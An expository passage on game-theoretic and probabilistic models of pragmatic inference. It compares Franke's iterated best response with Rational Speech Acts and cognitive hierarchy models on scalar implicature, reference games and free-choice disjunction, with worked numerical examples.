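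In the chain from L0, the speaker S1 uses "green monster" for the competitor but is indifferent between "red hat" and "purple monster" for the target, since either would lead L0 to the target half the time. L2 infers that "red hat" means the target, because S1 would never use it for the competitor, and that "purple monster" more likely means the distractor. So the signalling system first appears at S2 for speakers and at L2 for listeners.

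### Permission to take an apple or a pear

Franke's example "You may take an apple or a pear" is a harder test. Listeners usually interpret it as permission to take either fruit, which linguists call the free-choice reading. Literally, it means only that the speaker permits at least one of the two.

The reasoning that takes a listener from "some" to "not all" goes wrong for "You may take an apple or a pear", as Franke explains in *Free Choice from Iterated Best Response*. Because the speaker didn't say "You may take an apple", the listener should conclude that apples are off limits, and likewise pears. But then the speaker permitted nothing, which contradicts the sentence. The linguists Angelika Kratzer and Junko Shimoyama proposed a solution. In practice, people take "You may take an apple" to mean an apple and no pear. If the listener rejects that stronger meaning, and the matching one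 for pears, they are left with permission to take either. The difficulty is explaining when listeners compare a sentence with what its alternatives mean in practice and when they compare it with what those alternatives literally mean.

Iterated best response gives an answer because each player takes the level below as given. The three states of Franke's game are apple only, pear only and either. S0 has two true messages when the permission covers only one fruit, and three when it covers either. Schwarz works out the resulting posteriors for L1, which are in the middle column below. The right-hand column shows L3 after one more turn by each player.

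| Message | L1's posteriors | L3's posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| "an apple" | apple only 3/5, either 2/5 | apple only 3/4, either 1/4 |
| "a pear" | pear only 3/5, either 2/5 | pear only 3/4, either 1/4 |
| "an apple or a pear" | apple only 3/8, pear only 3/8, either 2/8 | either 1 |

L1 interprets "an apple" as apple only and "a pear" as pear only. After "an apple or a pear", L1 guesses one of the two single-fruit states, and so misses the free-choice reading. S2 therefore says "an apple" for apple only and "a pear" for pear only. If the speaker permits either fruit, L1 would misinterpret every message, so S2 picks at random among the three, all of which are true.

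This random choice makes the long sentence informative. L3 hears "an apple or a pear" and reasons that a speaker who permitted only apples would have said "an apple", and one who permitted only pears would have said "a pear". L3 concludes that the speaker must permit either. S4 then uses the long sentence only for that state, and the chain has reached a fixed point.

The chain from L0 reaches the same result through different steps. S1 prefers "an apple" or "a pear" even when either fruit is permissible, because L0 would be right half the time after those messages and only a third of the time after the long sentence. The long sentence is then a surprise message for L2, who takes it literally and might guess any of the three states. When either fruit is permissible, S3 uses the long sentence because it has a one-in-three chance of success, while the short messages are certain to fail. L4 therefore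 takes the long sentence to mean that either fruit is permitted.

In both chains the listener first strengthens "an apple" to "an apple and no pear" and later reasons from the strengthened meaning, much as Kratzer and Shimoyama proposed. Each player also reconsiders all the options, so L3 can recover the free-choice reading that L1 gave up. This would be impossible if each round could only rule out readings.

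Schwarz objects that the derivation is fragile, because if S2 preferred shorter messages even slightly, she would never use the long sentence and L3 would have nothing to learn from. By Franke's rules, though, a slight preference only delays the result. L3 would find the long sentence surprising and take it literally, and the chain would continue as it did from L0. Unequal priors are a bigger problem. If the listener gives the apple-only state a prior of 0.3 and the either state a prior of 0.5, then "an apple" favours the either state (0.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.17 against 0.3 × 1/2 = 0.15), and L1 no longer makes the inference that the rest of the derivation depends on.

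### Why the payoff never falls

In each of the three games, the success rate rises at every step until it reaches 100%. The rates happen to be the same in the chains starting from S0 and L0.

| Players | Game A | Game B | Apple or pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 with L0 | 62.5% | 58% | 43% |
| S0 with L1, or S1 with L0 | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| S2 with L1, or S1 with L2 | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| S2 with L3, or S3 with L2 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
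| S4 with L3, or S3 with L4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Franke proves that the expected payoff can't fall along a chain in any common-payoff signalling game. The proof is short. Let EU(S, L) be the average payoff as before, with each player choosing at random where the procedure leaves a tie. S2 is a best response to L1, so no speaker does better with L1 than S2 does, and in particular S0 doesn't:

EU(S0, L1) ≤ EU(S2, L1).

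L3 is in turn a best response to S2, so L1 can't do better with S2 than L3 does:

EU(S2, L1) ≤ EU(S2, L3).

The same two steps repeat throughout the chain, and the chain from L0 works the same way. The payoff must be common. The speaker's step raises the speaker's payoff, and it raises the listener's too only because both get the same amount.

Jäger and Ebert (2009), in *Pragmatic Rationalizability*, give an example in which the speaker's and listener's interests conflict. Sally is coming to dinner with Rasmus, who can't stand her and wants to serve whichever curry she dislikes. If he believes her when she says "mild", he will make it hot, so she should say the opposite of what she likes. If he expects that, he should make it mild when she says "mild". Then she should tell the truth, and he should go back to believing her. Each step helps one of them at the other's expense, and after four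 steps they are back at the start.

The inequalities compare neighbours in a chain, and they don't guarantee that more reasoning helps with every partner. In the apple-or-pear game, S1 succeeds half the time with the literal listener L0, but S4 succeeds only 4/9 of the time because it relies on an interpretation of the long sentence that L0 doesn't use.

Franke uses the rising payoff to prove that every chain reaches a fixed point in a finite common-payoff game. Each player has only finitely many possible lists of strategies, so the payoff can take only finitely many values and must eventually stop rising. If S2 does no better with L1 than S0 did, then everything S0 might say was already a best response to L1, and S2 keeps all of it, perhaps adding messages that do equally well. The speaker can add messages only finitely many times, after which the speaker's list and the listener's best response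 to it stay the same.

A fixed point of this kind is a Nash equilibrium, since each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. For games that pay 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise, Franke proves that it is also a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which means that the listener's reaction to a surprise message is a best response to some belief. Here the belief is that the message is true and that all the states in which it is true are equally likely.

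Such an equilibrium need not be a signalling system. Suppose we add a third state to Game A, in which Kiki doesn't know whether all of her friends are metalheads. "Some" is then the only thing she can sincerely say in two of the three states, and no code with two words for three states could succeed every time. Both chains settle on a tie. After "some", Bubu concludes that Kiki doesn't believe that all of her friends are metalheads, but can't tell whether she knows that some aren't. His prior breaks the tie in favour of "not all" if he thinks it slightly more likely that she knows, and the other way if he thinks it slightly more likely that she doesn't. People likewise draw the inference more strongly when they think the speaker is better informed.

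### How the starting point selects

Iterated best response selects a particular equilibrium here because the chain starts from the literal meanings. A pair of strategies that is already a signalling system stays the same however many steps the players take. If the chain started from the reversed pair in Game A, a rational Kiki would keep saying "all" for some-but-not-all. Swapping the literal meanings of "some" and "all" would make the procedure select the reversed pair.

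In Games A and B, the intended signalling system is the only truthful one, and the procedure explains how players could find it. The apple-or-pear game has three truthful signalling systems, and one of them uses "an apple or a pear" for apple only and "an apple" for either. A player at that equilibrium would have no reason to leave it. The chain of best responses from literal meaning doesn't reach it because the truth table isn't symmetrical. "An apple" is true in two states and the long sentence in three, and a speaker who permits one fruit has fewer true messages to choose from than one who permits either. Payoffs and priors don't reflect these differences, so the criteria based on them couldn't be used to choose between the systems.

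Franke describes literal meaning as a focal point, a more modest use of the idea than Schelling's, because the players only need to find a shared starting point salient, not the solution. Similarly, in *Explaining vague language* (2024), the selected pair is the limit of a sequence that starts from the linguistic meaning of the messages.

Iterated best response requires both players to have the same anchor and follow the same rules. *Regularized Conventions* (2023) contrasts approaches of this kind, which assume that speakers and listeners run a specific algorithm from a specific starting point, with having them maximise a known objective. The payoff rises at each step, but each player holds the partner fixed while improving, so the chain can stop at any point where neither can gain alone. A shared anchor also does not guarantee that the result matches ordinary usage. The same truth table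 fits "Martha is in love with Alf or Bert", which nobody takes to mean that she loves both.

### Allowing for more than one belief

These derivations depend heavily on the assumption of unbiased beliefs. But a speaker who thinks the listener might interpret "an apple" in two ways has no obvious reason to consider the two equally likely. Jäger and Ebert drop the assumption. Their chain starts from the literal listener only, and each player keeps every strategy that is a best response to some belief about the partner, as long as that belief gives some probability to each strategy the partner might use. They call a strategy pragmatically rationalizable if it keeps reappearing however long the chain runs. The definition still applies if the chain cycles, as it does with Sally and Rasmus.

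After a surprise message, their listener assumes that the message is true but may otherwise hold any belief about why the speaker sent it. Their example contrasts "John stopped the car" with "John made the car stop". The two sentences have the same literal meaning, but the longer one suggests something unusual, such as driving into a wall. The ordinary kind of stopping has probability 3/4, each player gains 5 if the listener understands correctly, and using the longer sentence lowers the speaker's payoff by 1.

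L0 takes both sentences to mean the ordinary kind, so S1 never uses the long one, which takes more effort. The long form therefore surprises L2, who may or may not infer that the speaker meant something unusual. If something unusual did happen, S3 uses the long form, because it might work and the short form would certainly fail. For the ordinary kind, S3 uses the short form, which takes less effort and is sure to work. L4 concludes that only an unusual event could have led a speaker to use the long form. Parikh's criterion selected the same code for the sheriff, but here the players reach it by steps that each of them could take. This result depends on how L2 treats the surprise. A listener who fell back on the prior would guess the ordinary kind after either form, and no speaker would ever have a reason to use the long one.

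Jäger and Ebert also show how "some" can come to mean "not all" even when the speaker could have said "some but not all", an alternative that blocked the inference in Grice's account. In their version, the speaker loses 2 points for using the longer phrase. The right action by the listener is worth 10, the wrong one 0, and a safe default 9. A literal listener who hears "some" chooses the default, since guessing would yield 5 on average. When some but not all is true, the speaker gets 9 by saying "some" and 8 by saying "some but not all", so she says "some". When all is true, she says "all" and gets 10. The next listener can therefore take "some" to mean "not all".

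If the default were worth only 6, being explicit would yield more and speakers wouldn't use "some". Jäger and Ebert suppose that the players don't know which of the two default values applies to the other player. A listener who hears "some" can still infer that the speaker has the default worth 9 and means not all. Once listeners interpret it this way, "some" gets the speaker 10 with nothing deducted, whichever default applies.

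Their variant agrees with Franke's on Games A and B but fails to produce the right reading for the apple and the pear. L0 might interpret "an apple" as apple only or as either, and might interpret the long sentence as any of the three states. Without unbiased beliefs, a speaker who permits only apples might be confident that L0 will understand the long sentence and doubtful about the short one, so both remain possible. Every true message remains possible in every state, so the next listener can rule out nothing, and further iteration adds nothing to the literal meaning. Franke gives this as a reason for assuming unbiased beliefs. This shows why the assumption is useful, but the fact that it produces the right reading is weak evidence that listeners have such beliefs.

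### Facing a mixture of lower levels

In level-k reasoning, a level-3 player thinks that everyone else is at level 2. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, find this implausible. They propose that a player at level k faces a mixture of players from level 0 up to level k − 1, and knows how common these are relative to each other. If f(h) is the actual share of players at level h, a level-k player believes that the share is

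g(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)).

The player ignores everyone at the same level or higher, which Camerer and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. For f they use the Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average number of steps. With an average of 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. A level-3 player expects 28% at level 0, 41% at level 1 and 31% at level 2. These beliefs get closer to the truth as the level rises, whereas the belief that everyone is exactly one level below gets further from it.

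In *A generalized cognitive hierarchy model of games*, Chong, Ho and Camerer connect the cognitive hierarchy and level-k models by raising the frequencies of the lower levels to a power that represents how much the player stereotypes others. A power of 1 gives the cognitive hierarchy. As the power grows without limit, the player attends only to the most common lower level, which gives a variant of level-k.

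Cognitive hierarchies converge much as level-k chains do. Camerer and colleagues show that once a player at some level uses a pure equilibrium strategy (one without randomising), everyone at a higher level uses it too. The player one level up faces the same mixture of lower-level players, plus some who use the equilibrium strategy, and that strategy is a best response to both groups.

With literal players at level 0, the cognitive hierarchy gives the same results as level-k in Games A and B. Every player above level 0 uses the intended code in Game A, and every player above level 1 does so in Game B. But the cognitive hierarchy does not produce the free-choice reading. A level-2 speaker who permits either fruit knows that L1 would misinterpret all three messages, so only the literal listeners in the mixture affect the speaker's choice. Those listeners would be right half the time after "an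 apple" and a third of the time after the long sentence, so the speaker says "an apple" or "a pear".

In Franke's chain from L0, the corresponding step made the long sentence a surprise, which led the listener to reconsider its meaning. Here it is never a surprise, because the mixture always includes literal speakers, who sometimes say it. Camerer and colleagues count this as an advantage of their model, because it needs no special rules for events of probability zero. In this game, the listener therefore attributes the long sentence to a literal speaker and guesses apple only or pear only, as L1 does. Players at higher levels face the same comparison between a half and a third, so they make the same choices and succeed two-thirds of the time. Reducing the share of literal players doesn't help as long as it stays above zero.

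## Choosing between exact and probabilistic responses

In iterated best response, players always choose the best option, even if it is only slightly better. A speaker whose chances of success are 51% with one message and 50% with another never uses the second. Rational Speech Acts, a family of models that the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, also starts from literal meaning and alternates between speaker and listener. But its speakers favour better messages without always choosing the best one, and its listeners revise how likely they think each state is instead of guessing one.

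### The recursion

The standard version, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, explain step by step, has three players. The literal listener, L0, rules out the states in which the message is false and keeps the prior odds between the others:

L0(t | m) ∝ P(t) if m is true in t, and 0 otherwise.

Here t is a state, m is a message, and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each state by its sum over all states makes the probabilities add up to 1.

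The speaker, S1, values a message by how strongly it would make L0 believe the actual state, less the cost C(m) of saying it. She then chooses each message in proportion to the exponential of α times that value:

U(m, t) = log L0(t | m) − C(m)

S1(m | t) ∝ exp(α × U(m, t)).

The number α is the rationality parameter, which sets how strongly she favours the better message. The next listener applies Bayes' rule to her behaviour:

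L2(t | m) ∝ P(t) × S1(m | t).

L2 is the "pragmatic listener" of the literature, which usually labels it L1. A modeller can add depth by repeating the last two steps with L2 in place of L0, which gives S3, then L4, and so on.

The logarithm of a probability is 0 at certainty and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. S1 therefore never uses a message that is false in the actual state, whatever the value of α. The formula is easier to use by hand in the form that *(RSA)^2* (2025) derives, where the exponential and the logarithm cancel:

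S1(m | t) ∝ L0(t | m)^α × exp(−α × C(m)).

Without message costs, the speaker's probabilities are the listener's probabilities raised to the power α and rescaled. Scontras and colleagues point out that, with costs included, the speaker rule is a product of three terms that match Grice's expectations that a speaker is truthful, prefers messages that are true in fewer states, and prefers lower-cost messages. A higher α strengthens both preferences but leaves truthfulness unchanged, which fits the special status Grice gave it.

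### What alpha does

In Game A with α = 1, equal priors and no costs, L0 gives each state probability 1/2 after hearing "some". If all of Kiki's friends are metalheads, S1 gives "some" a weight of 1/2 and "all" a weight of 1, so S1 says "some" one time in three. If only some of them are, S1 always says "some". After hearing "some", L2 therefore believes "not all" with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. When all are metalheads, S3 gives "some" a weight of 1/4 and "all" a weight of 1, so S3 says "some" one time in five, and L4 believes "not all" with probability 5/6. The probability that the listener gives to "all" after hearing "some" falls from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on, but never reaches zero.

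When all is true and α = 4, the speaker S1 gives "some" a weight of (1/2)^4 = 1/16 and "all" a weight of 1, so she says "some" only one time in 17. She always says "some" when "not all" is true, so after a single round the listener L2, on hearing "some", assigns a probability of 17/18 to "not all".

| Listener's belief | L0 | L2, α = 1 | L4, α = 1 | L2, α = 4 | L4, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
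| Game A: "some" means not all | 50% | 75% | 83% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Game B: "red hat" means the target | 50% | 60% | 69% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Game B: "purple monster" means the distractor | 50% | 67% | 74% | 67% | 98% |

Raising α can't always replace adding rounds. The two are nearly interchangeable in Game A, where one round with α = 2 gives 5/6, exactly what two rounds with α = 1 give. The last row of the table shows a case where they differ. S1 has two equally good messages for the target, "red hat" and "purple monster", and uses each half the time however high α is, so L2's probability for the distractor can't exceed 2/3. Only a further round helps, because L2 interprets "red hat" as the target and S3 can take advantage of that.

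### Exact best response as a limit

As α grows, the speaker's choices approach exact best responses. When the state is "all" in Game A, S1 says "some" one time in three at α = 1, one time in 17 at α = 4 and one time in 1,025 at α = 10. In the limit she always says "all". Messages that tie for best have equal weights at every α, so in the limit she chooses among them with equal probability, as Franke's players expect of each other when their beliefs are unbiased.

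The limit applies only to the speaker. As α goes to infinity, a listener who hears "purple monster" still assigns probability two-thirds to the distractor, whereas Franke's listener always chooses it. Recovering his model also requires the listener to choose the most likely state.

Another difference is that at any finite α, no message that is true in some state surprises the listener. S1 uses every true message now and then, so Bayes' rule always applies. But the derivation of the free-choice reading of "You may take an apple or a pear" relied on the listener being surprised by the long sentence and falling back on its literal meaning. At a very high α, S1 almost never uses the long sentence, and she uses it about half as often when she permits either fruit as when she permits only one, because permitting either gives her two better messages instead of one. After the long sentence, L2's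 belief therefore tends to 2/5 for apple only, 2/5 for pear only and 1/5 for either, which is below the prior of 1/3 for either.

More rounds of probabilistic reasoning don't produce free choice. "An apple" and the long sentence always leave the listener with the same odds between apple only and either fruit, so a speaker who permits either fruit never has a special reason to use the long sentence. After hearing the long sentence, the listener assigns a probability between 1/5 and 1/4 to either fruit being permitted, at every α and every depth. Schwarz makes the same point about high values of α. Free choice follows only if α is taken to infinity before iterating, rather than after.

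### What speaks for each rule

Exact responses are easy to compute, since in the simplest games one only has to count true messages, and they have no parameter to estimate. The chain of responses reaches a definite equilibrium after finitely many steps, so the modeller can say what a message comes to mean, whereas a probabilistic listener may only approach a settled interpretation. Sometimes a speaker also has to produce one message and has no use for a distribution. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) describes a system that looks for a description that fully distinguishes its target. If it runs out of attempts, a final module returns the single highest-scoring description, although according to the paper it could return a Rational Speech Acts distribution instead.

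The drawback of exact responses is that tiny differences can have large effects. Suppose "purple monster" costs 0.01 more than "red hat" in Game B. The exact S1, who was indifferent between them for the target, now says "red hat" every time. At α = 4, the probabilistic S1 says it 51% of the time. People's choices in experiments vary, but an exact model gives probability zero to every option except the best, so a single participant who chooses another option contradicts it. A probabilistic model gives every true message some probability, and a researcher can estimate α from how often people choose each message.

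Graded beliefs also combine more sensibly with the listener's prior beliefs. Suppose Bubu is initially 90% sure that all of Kiki's friends are metalheads, and Kiki, reasoning about a literal listener with equal priors, says "some". At α = 1, Bubu compares 0.1 × 1 with 0.9 × 1/3 and becomes 25% confident that not all of them are metalheads. He has drawn the inference, since his confidence rose from 10%, but he still thinks it more likely that all of them are. Scontras and colleagues suggest measuring a message's implicature by how much it changes the listener's beliefs compared with a literal interpretation. The exact S1 never says "some" when all of them are metalheads, so the exact L2 becomes certain that not all are, however unlikely he thought that was before.

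I'd expect most people to behave more like the first Bubu, though that's a guess.

 

### Whether a listener has to choose

Schwarz's main objection to iterated best response is that it makes the listener choose an interpretation when he should remain uncertain. When L1 in Game A hears "some" from a literal speaker, he becomes 2/3 confident that not all of the friends are metalheads. In Franke's model he then chooses that interpretation. Schwarz argues that someone who is 2/3 confident would accept some bets on "not all" and refuse others, depending on the odds. He would not act as if it were settled, or add it to what both sides take for granted. In Rational Speech Acts, the listener just keeps the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

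Schwarz then shows that the listener's choice is unnecessary. Suppose L1 keeps his credence of 2/3, and S2 wants the listener to be as confident as possible of the true state. If all is true, "all" makes L1 certain of it and "some" leaves him only 1/3 confident, so S2 says "all". L3 can now be sure what both words mean. The players reach the same equilibrium as in Franke's model, but one listener later. Schwarz suspects that every model of Franke's kind can be converted in this way, because the next speaker's choice narrows down what a message means, as the listener's choice did before. The converted model combines an exact speaker, who always chooses the best message, with a Bayesian listener.

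In the converted model, the signalling system for the apple and pear example first appears at S6, whereas Franke's speaker reaches it at S4. L3 does not expect the long sentence, so Schwarz has to stipulate that L3 keeps his prior beliefs on hearing it. The derivation also fails if the listener thinks "apple only" even slightly more likely than "pear only", or if S4 slightly prefers short sentences. Schwarz finds neither version convincing.

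The objection can be answered within Franke's model. When a correct guess has a payoff of 1 and a wrong guess 0, it is rational to guess the likelier state whether its probability is 51% or 99%. A listener in a reference game is in this situation because they have to point at something. Franke also says that he is describing an idealised competence, and he calls it ludicrous to suppose that people calculate through the levels for every implicature.

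That defence depends on the payoffs. In the earlier variant of Game A where Bubu could decline to guess and both players got 0.7 for certain, a listener with 2/3 confidence should decline. Payoffs can also make Schwarz's listener the rational one. Suppose the listener has to state a probability for each state and gets the logarithm of the probability he gave to the true one. His best response is then to state 2/3 and 1/3, because claiming certainty would bring him an unlimited loss one time in three. So a modeller can settle much of the dispute by asking what the listener has to do with the message. *Explaining vague language* gives a case where the listener's beliefs matter. Its speaker thinks that 40 people probably came to an event, with 30 and 50 as the main alternatives. The paper scores each message by how far the listener's resulting beliefs are from hers, so lower is better. "Around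 40" scores 0.65, while "between 10 and 70", the best of the precise messages that don't exclude anything she thinks possible, scores 0.89.

### What the recursion maximises

The Bayesian listener is thus an exact best responder in a game with logarithmic payoffs, but the speaker, who knowingly uses worse messages, is not. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, prove that the two nevertheless maximise one quantity between them:

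G(S, L) = H(S) + α × E(S, L).

E is the expected utility, the average of log L(t | m) − C(m) over the states and the messages the speaker sends in them. H is the entropy of the speaker's choices, which measures how unpredictable her message is to someone who knows the state. It is zero if she always uses the same message in a given state, and largest if she picks all messages with equal probability. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret choosing a message as taking more effort the less random the choice is, so for them G is a trade-off between being understood and saving effort.

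In the state "all" of Game A, with L0 listening and α = 1, always saying "all" contributes 0 to this sum, since the listener is certain and the speaker is predictable. Saying each word half the time gives 0.69 − 0.35 ≈ 0.35. Saying "some" one time in three, as S1 does, gives 0.41, the maximum.

The proof fixes one player's strategy and finds the strategy for the other that maximises G. This is the exponential rule for the speaker and Bayes' rule for the listener. Neither step can lower G, and G has an upper limit, so its value converges. It may converge to a local maximum, where small changes to the strategies can't raise G but a quite different pair of strategies would give a higher value.

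Earlier researchers had conjectured from simulations that deeper reasoning always raises expected utility. The conjecture doesn't follow from the theorem, and Zaslavsky and colleagues show that it is false. The listener's step can't lower expected utility, because the entropy term H depends only on the speaker. The speaker's step can lower it if H rises enough to compensate.

Suppose two paint samples are both between blue and green, one a little bluer than the other. Neither word is plainly false of either sample, but L0 is 90% sure of the bluer one after "blue" and 90% sure of the greener one after "green". Each round of speaker and listener raises these 9 to 1 odds to the power α. With α = 2 they rise to 81 to 1 and then 6,561 to 1, with α = 1 they stay the same, and with α = 1/2 they fall to 3 to 1 and then about 1.7 to 1. If α = 1/2 and the listener always guesses the likelier sample,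 the players succeed 75% of the time with S1, 63% with S3 and 57% with S5, approaching the 50% expected from random guessing, even though G rises throughout.

Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that α = 1 is the threshold more generally, when states are equally likely, messages have equal costs, there are as many messages as states, and every message applies at least slightly to every state. G is highest for a speaker who chooses messages at random when α is below 1, and for a perfect code when α is above 1. In their simulation with three states, expected utility fell at α = 0.9 and rose at α = 1.2.

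Words that are strictly true or false prevent the complete collapse, because a speaker can't use "all" when it is false. Game A with α = 1/2 improves with depth, but L's belief in "not all" rises through 71% and 74% towards a limit of 75%. Expected utility can't fall if the first speaker is as random as the literal meanings allow, and Zaslavsky and colleagues suspect that earlier simulations didn't show the problem because they started close to that point.

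Franke proved that with exact responses the payoff never falls along the chain, and the formula for G explains why the two results differ. The exact speaker maximises only the payoff, whereas the probabilistic speaker may give up some expected utility, but never more than her gain in entropy divided by α. With two messages, entropy can't exceed 0.69, so at α = 4 a step can lower expected utility by at most 0.17, and this limit approaches zero as α grows. However, the two results concern different payoffs. Franke's is the rate of correct guesses, while Zaslavsky and colleagues' is the average logarithm of the listener's confidence in the truth, and a change that raises one can lower the other.

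Rewarding entropy can make a speaker vary her words even when this doesn't help the listener. Zaslavsky and colleagues add a word like "friend", which is true of everyone, to a reference game with the same structure as Game B. At α = 3, the speaker already has a perfect code, but she uses "friend" as a second name for one of the people because this raises H without making her less accurate. At α = 0.5, she uses all the words almost equally often. Their alternative comes from rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of accuracy. It penalises the information that messages carry about the state instead of rewarding randomness. This adds one factor to the speaker's rule, how often the previous speaker used each message overall. At α = 0.5, this speaker just says "friend", which is sensible when accuracy has little weight. The two versions fit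 the data from one experiment about equally well, so the case for the alternative is mostly theoretical. *Collaborative Rational Speech Act* (2025) extends the information-theoretic approach to dialogues with several turns, such as a physician narrowing down a diagnosis.

Neither the payoff criteria nor these two quantities distinguish the reversed pair in Game A from the intuitive one. The recursion avoids the reversed pair only because it starts from L0.

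## When iteration does not select, and searching for an equilibrium directly

Iterated best response and Rational Speech Acts never compare the equilibria with one another. Each follows a single path from the literal meanings, and only differences in the truth table, the priors and the message costs can affect its direction. In some games there are no such differences, and the players stay where they began. In others the path ends at a code that wastes a message, or at one that no English speaker uses.

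### Words with the same literal meaning

Suppose Kiki can't say "all" and must choose between "some" and "a few". Both are literally true whether all or only some of her friends are metalheads. There are two perfect codes, one for each way of matching the words to the states. S0 picks each word half the time in either state, so L1 learns nothing from the words and has to guess. S2 then has no reason to prefer either word. The success rate is 50% at every step, and Rational Speech Acts does no better at any α.

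This can happen even when no two words are synonyms. Ann wears a hat and a scarf, Ben a scarf and glasses, and Cat glasses and a hat. A speaker has to pick out one of them with "hat", "scarf" or "glasses". Each word is true of two people, and two words are true of each person, so both chains again stay at 50%. Yet two perfect codes use only true descriptions: "hat" for Ann, "scarf" for Ben and "glasses" for Cat, or "scarf" for Ann, "glasses" for Ben and "hat" for Cat.

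This failure is easy to spot, because the lists at level 0 are already the final ones. The result is still an equilibrium, so it doesn't contradict Franke's proof that the chain ends at an equilibrium. Telling each player to break ties by picking one of the two perfect codes doesn't help either. Two strangers would pick the same code half the time and fail completely otherwise, so their average success rate would still be 50%.

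### A frequent state and a rare one

Different priors and costs can break such a tie. In the manner game, one state is frequent and the other rare, and the speaker has a short message and a long one, both true in both states. Here the frequent state has probability 2/3, the short message costs 0.1 and the long one costs 0.2. People use the short form for the ordinary case and the long form for the unusual one. For example, if someone tells you that the corners of Sue's lips turned slightly upwards, you suspect that she didn't really smile.

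L1 assumes a literal speaker and guesses the frequent state after either message. S2 therefore sends the short message in both states, since it takes less effort and neither message would make L1 guess the rare state. L3 then doesn't expect the long message. If he falls back on the prior when he hears it, he guesses the frequent state after both messages, and the chain has reached a fixed point with a success rate of 67%. The signs of this failure are an unused message and a state that no message conveys.

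*Interpretation of Optimal Signals* (Franke 2007) showed that one more step can be enough. Its listener may answer with a set of states, and among sets that contain the true state, larger ones have lower payoffs. Suppose L3 takes the surprising long message literally, as meaning either state. In the rare state, S4 then does better with the long message, which gets a partly right answer, than with the short one, which is sure to fail. L5 therefore takes the long message to mean the rare state. Jäger and Ebert's example of John making the car stop worked in much the same way.

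The result depends on L3's interpretation of the long message, which Franke defends with Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion. A speaker in the frequent state is already understood with the short message and could not gain from the long one, however the listener interpreted it. A listener who hears the long message should therefore not conclude that the state is the frequent one. This argument is reasonable, but it adds a principle that does not follow from best responses alone.

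Rational Speech Acts never produces a surprise here, and it fails for a different reason. L0 gives the frequent state probability 2/3 after either message, so the messages differ only in cost, and S1 favours the short one equally in both states, sending it 60% of the time at α = 4. L2 therefore learns nothing from her choice, his belief stays at 2/3, and every later round is the same. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, attribute the failure to the fact that the game has several equilibria. Their model makes the players uncertain about what the words literally mean.

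A simplified version of their idea shows how this breaks the tie. Suppose each message might literally cover both states, only the frequent one or only the rare one. The speaker knows which, and L2 doesn't. Leave out the two combinations in which neither message covers one of the states, and treat the other seven as equally likely. If the long message means only the rare state and the short one covers both, a speaker in the rare state uses the long message 98% of the time, because the short one would leave L0 only 1/3 confident of the truth. If the long message means only the frequent state, a speaker in the frequent state uses it just 77% of the time, since L0 already leans that way and the short message is cheaper. Averaged over all seven combinations, the long message is very slightly better evidence for the rare state, and further rounds enlarge the difference. At α = 4 the numbers are:

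| Belief that the state is frequent | L2 | L4 | L6 | L8 | L10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the short message | 67% | 69% | 75% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| After the long message | 66% | 64% | 54% | 26% | 1% |

If the messages cost the same, the beliefs stay at 2/3. The derivation also takes many rounds at this α, probably more than a person would go through.

A related problem arises when one answer is a longer way of saying the other. Asked whether John or Mary came to the party, someone might answer "John" or "John, or John and Mary". Both answers are true in the same circumstances, but the second suggests that the speaker thinks Mary may have come too. Franke derives this by giving the longer answer a small penalty and assuming that the speaker probably knows the facts. S1 uses "John" both when she knows Mary did not come and when she is unsure. L2 takes "John" to mean that Mary did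 not come and does not expect the longer answer, so S3 uses the longer answer when she is unsure.

### Three fruits

Under iterated best response, the listener correctly interprets "You may take an apple or a pear" as permission to take whichever one they like. The derivation doesn't extend to "You may take an apple, a pear or a plum". There are seven states, one for each set of fruits the speaker might permit, and seven sentences, which name one fruit, two fruits joined by "or", or all three. A perfect and truthful code exists, because each sentence can stand for permission to take any of the fruits it names and no others.

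A literal speaker has four true sentences if she permits one fruit, six if she permits two, and seven if she permits all three. L1 therefore interprets every sentence as permission for a single fruit. S2 can't convey any larger permission, so in those states she picks at random among the true sentences. L3 infers that a sentence with "or" means more than one fruit, but concludes that it means exactly two, since S2 then picks from six sentences instead of seven. He can't tell which two, because "an apple or a pear" is also true when the speaker permits apples and plums. The chain stops there, with a success rate of 57%.

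The chain from L0 also ends at 57%, but with different meanings. The sentence naming all three fruits goes unused, and the sentences naming two are ambiguous between the three two-fruit states and the state in which everything is allowed. Franke reports both results and calls them nonsensical. He can repair them by assuming that sentences carry a larger penalty the more fruits they name and that states are likelier the fewer fruits they permit. He doubts the repair is necessary, because people may reason through the simple case and extend the pattern to longer lists. That is plausible, but then the procedure explains only the simple case, and the longer lists need another explanation.

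The result also depends on which states and sentences the modeller includes. Without the three states in which exactly two fruits are allowed and the three sentences that name exactly two, both chains reach the intended reading.

### What the modeller lists

The truth table for the apple and the pear also fits "Martha is in love with Alf or Bert", as an earlier section noted. The procedure therefore predicts that the sentence means she loves both. Franke works through several ways of setting up the game:

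| What the modeller adds to the sentences "Alf", "Bert" and "Alf or Bert" | What "Alf or Bert" comes to mean |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She loves both |
| The sentence "Alf and Bert" | Speakers never use it, and listeners take it literally |
| States in which the speaker is unsure | The speaker doesn't know which |
| Both additions | The speaker doesn't know which, and doesn't believe that she loves both |

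The last two rows match ordinary usage. Franke argues that the first two results aren't wrong in themselves, because they follow from the assumption that the speaker knows whom Martha loves, and people rarely use "or" in that situation. He suggests that a listener who finds a sentence surprising or redundant might then consider that the speaker is unsure, but admits that this is only a sketch. Without a rule for when listeners consider this, the modeller must already know the right reading to choose the right game.

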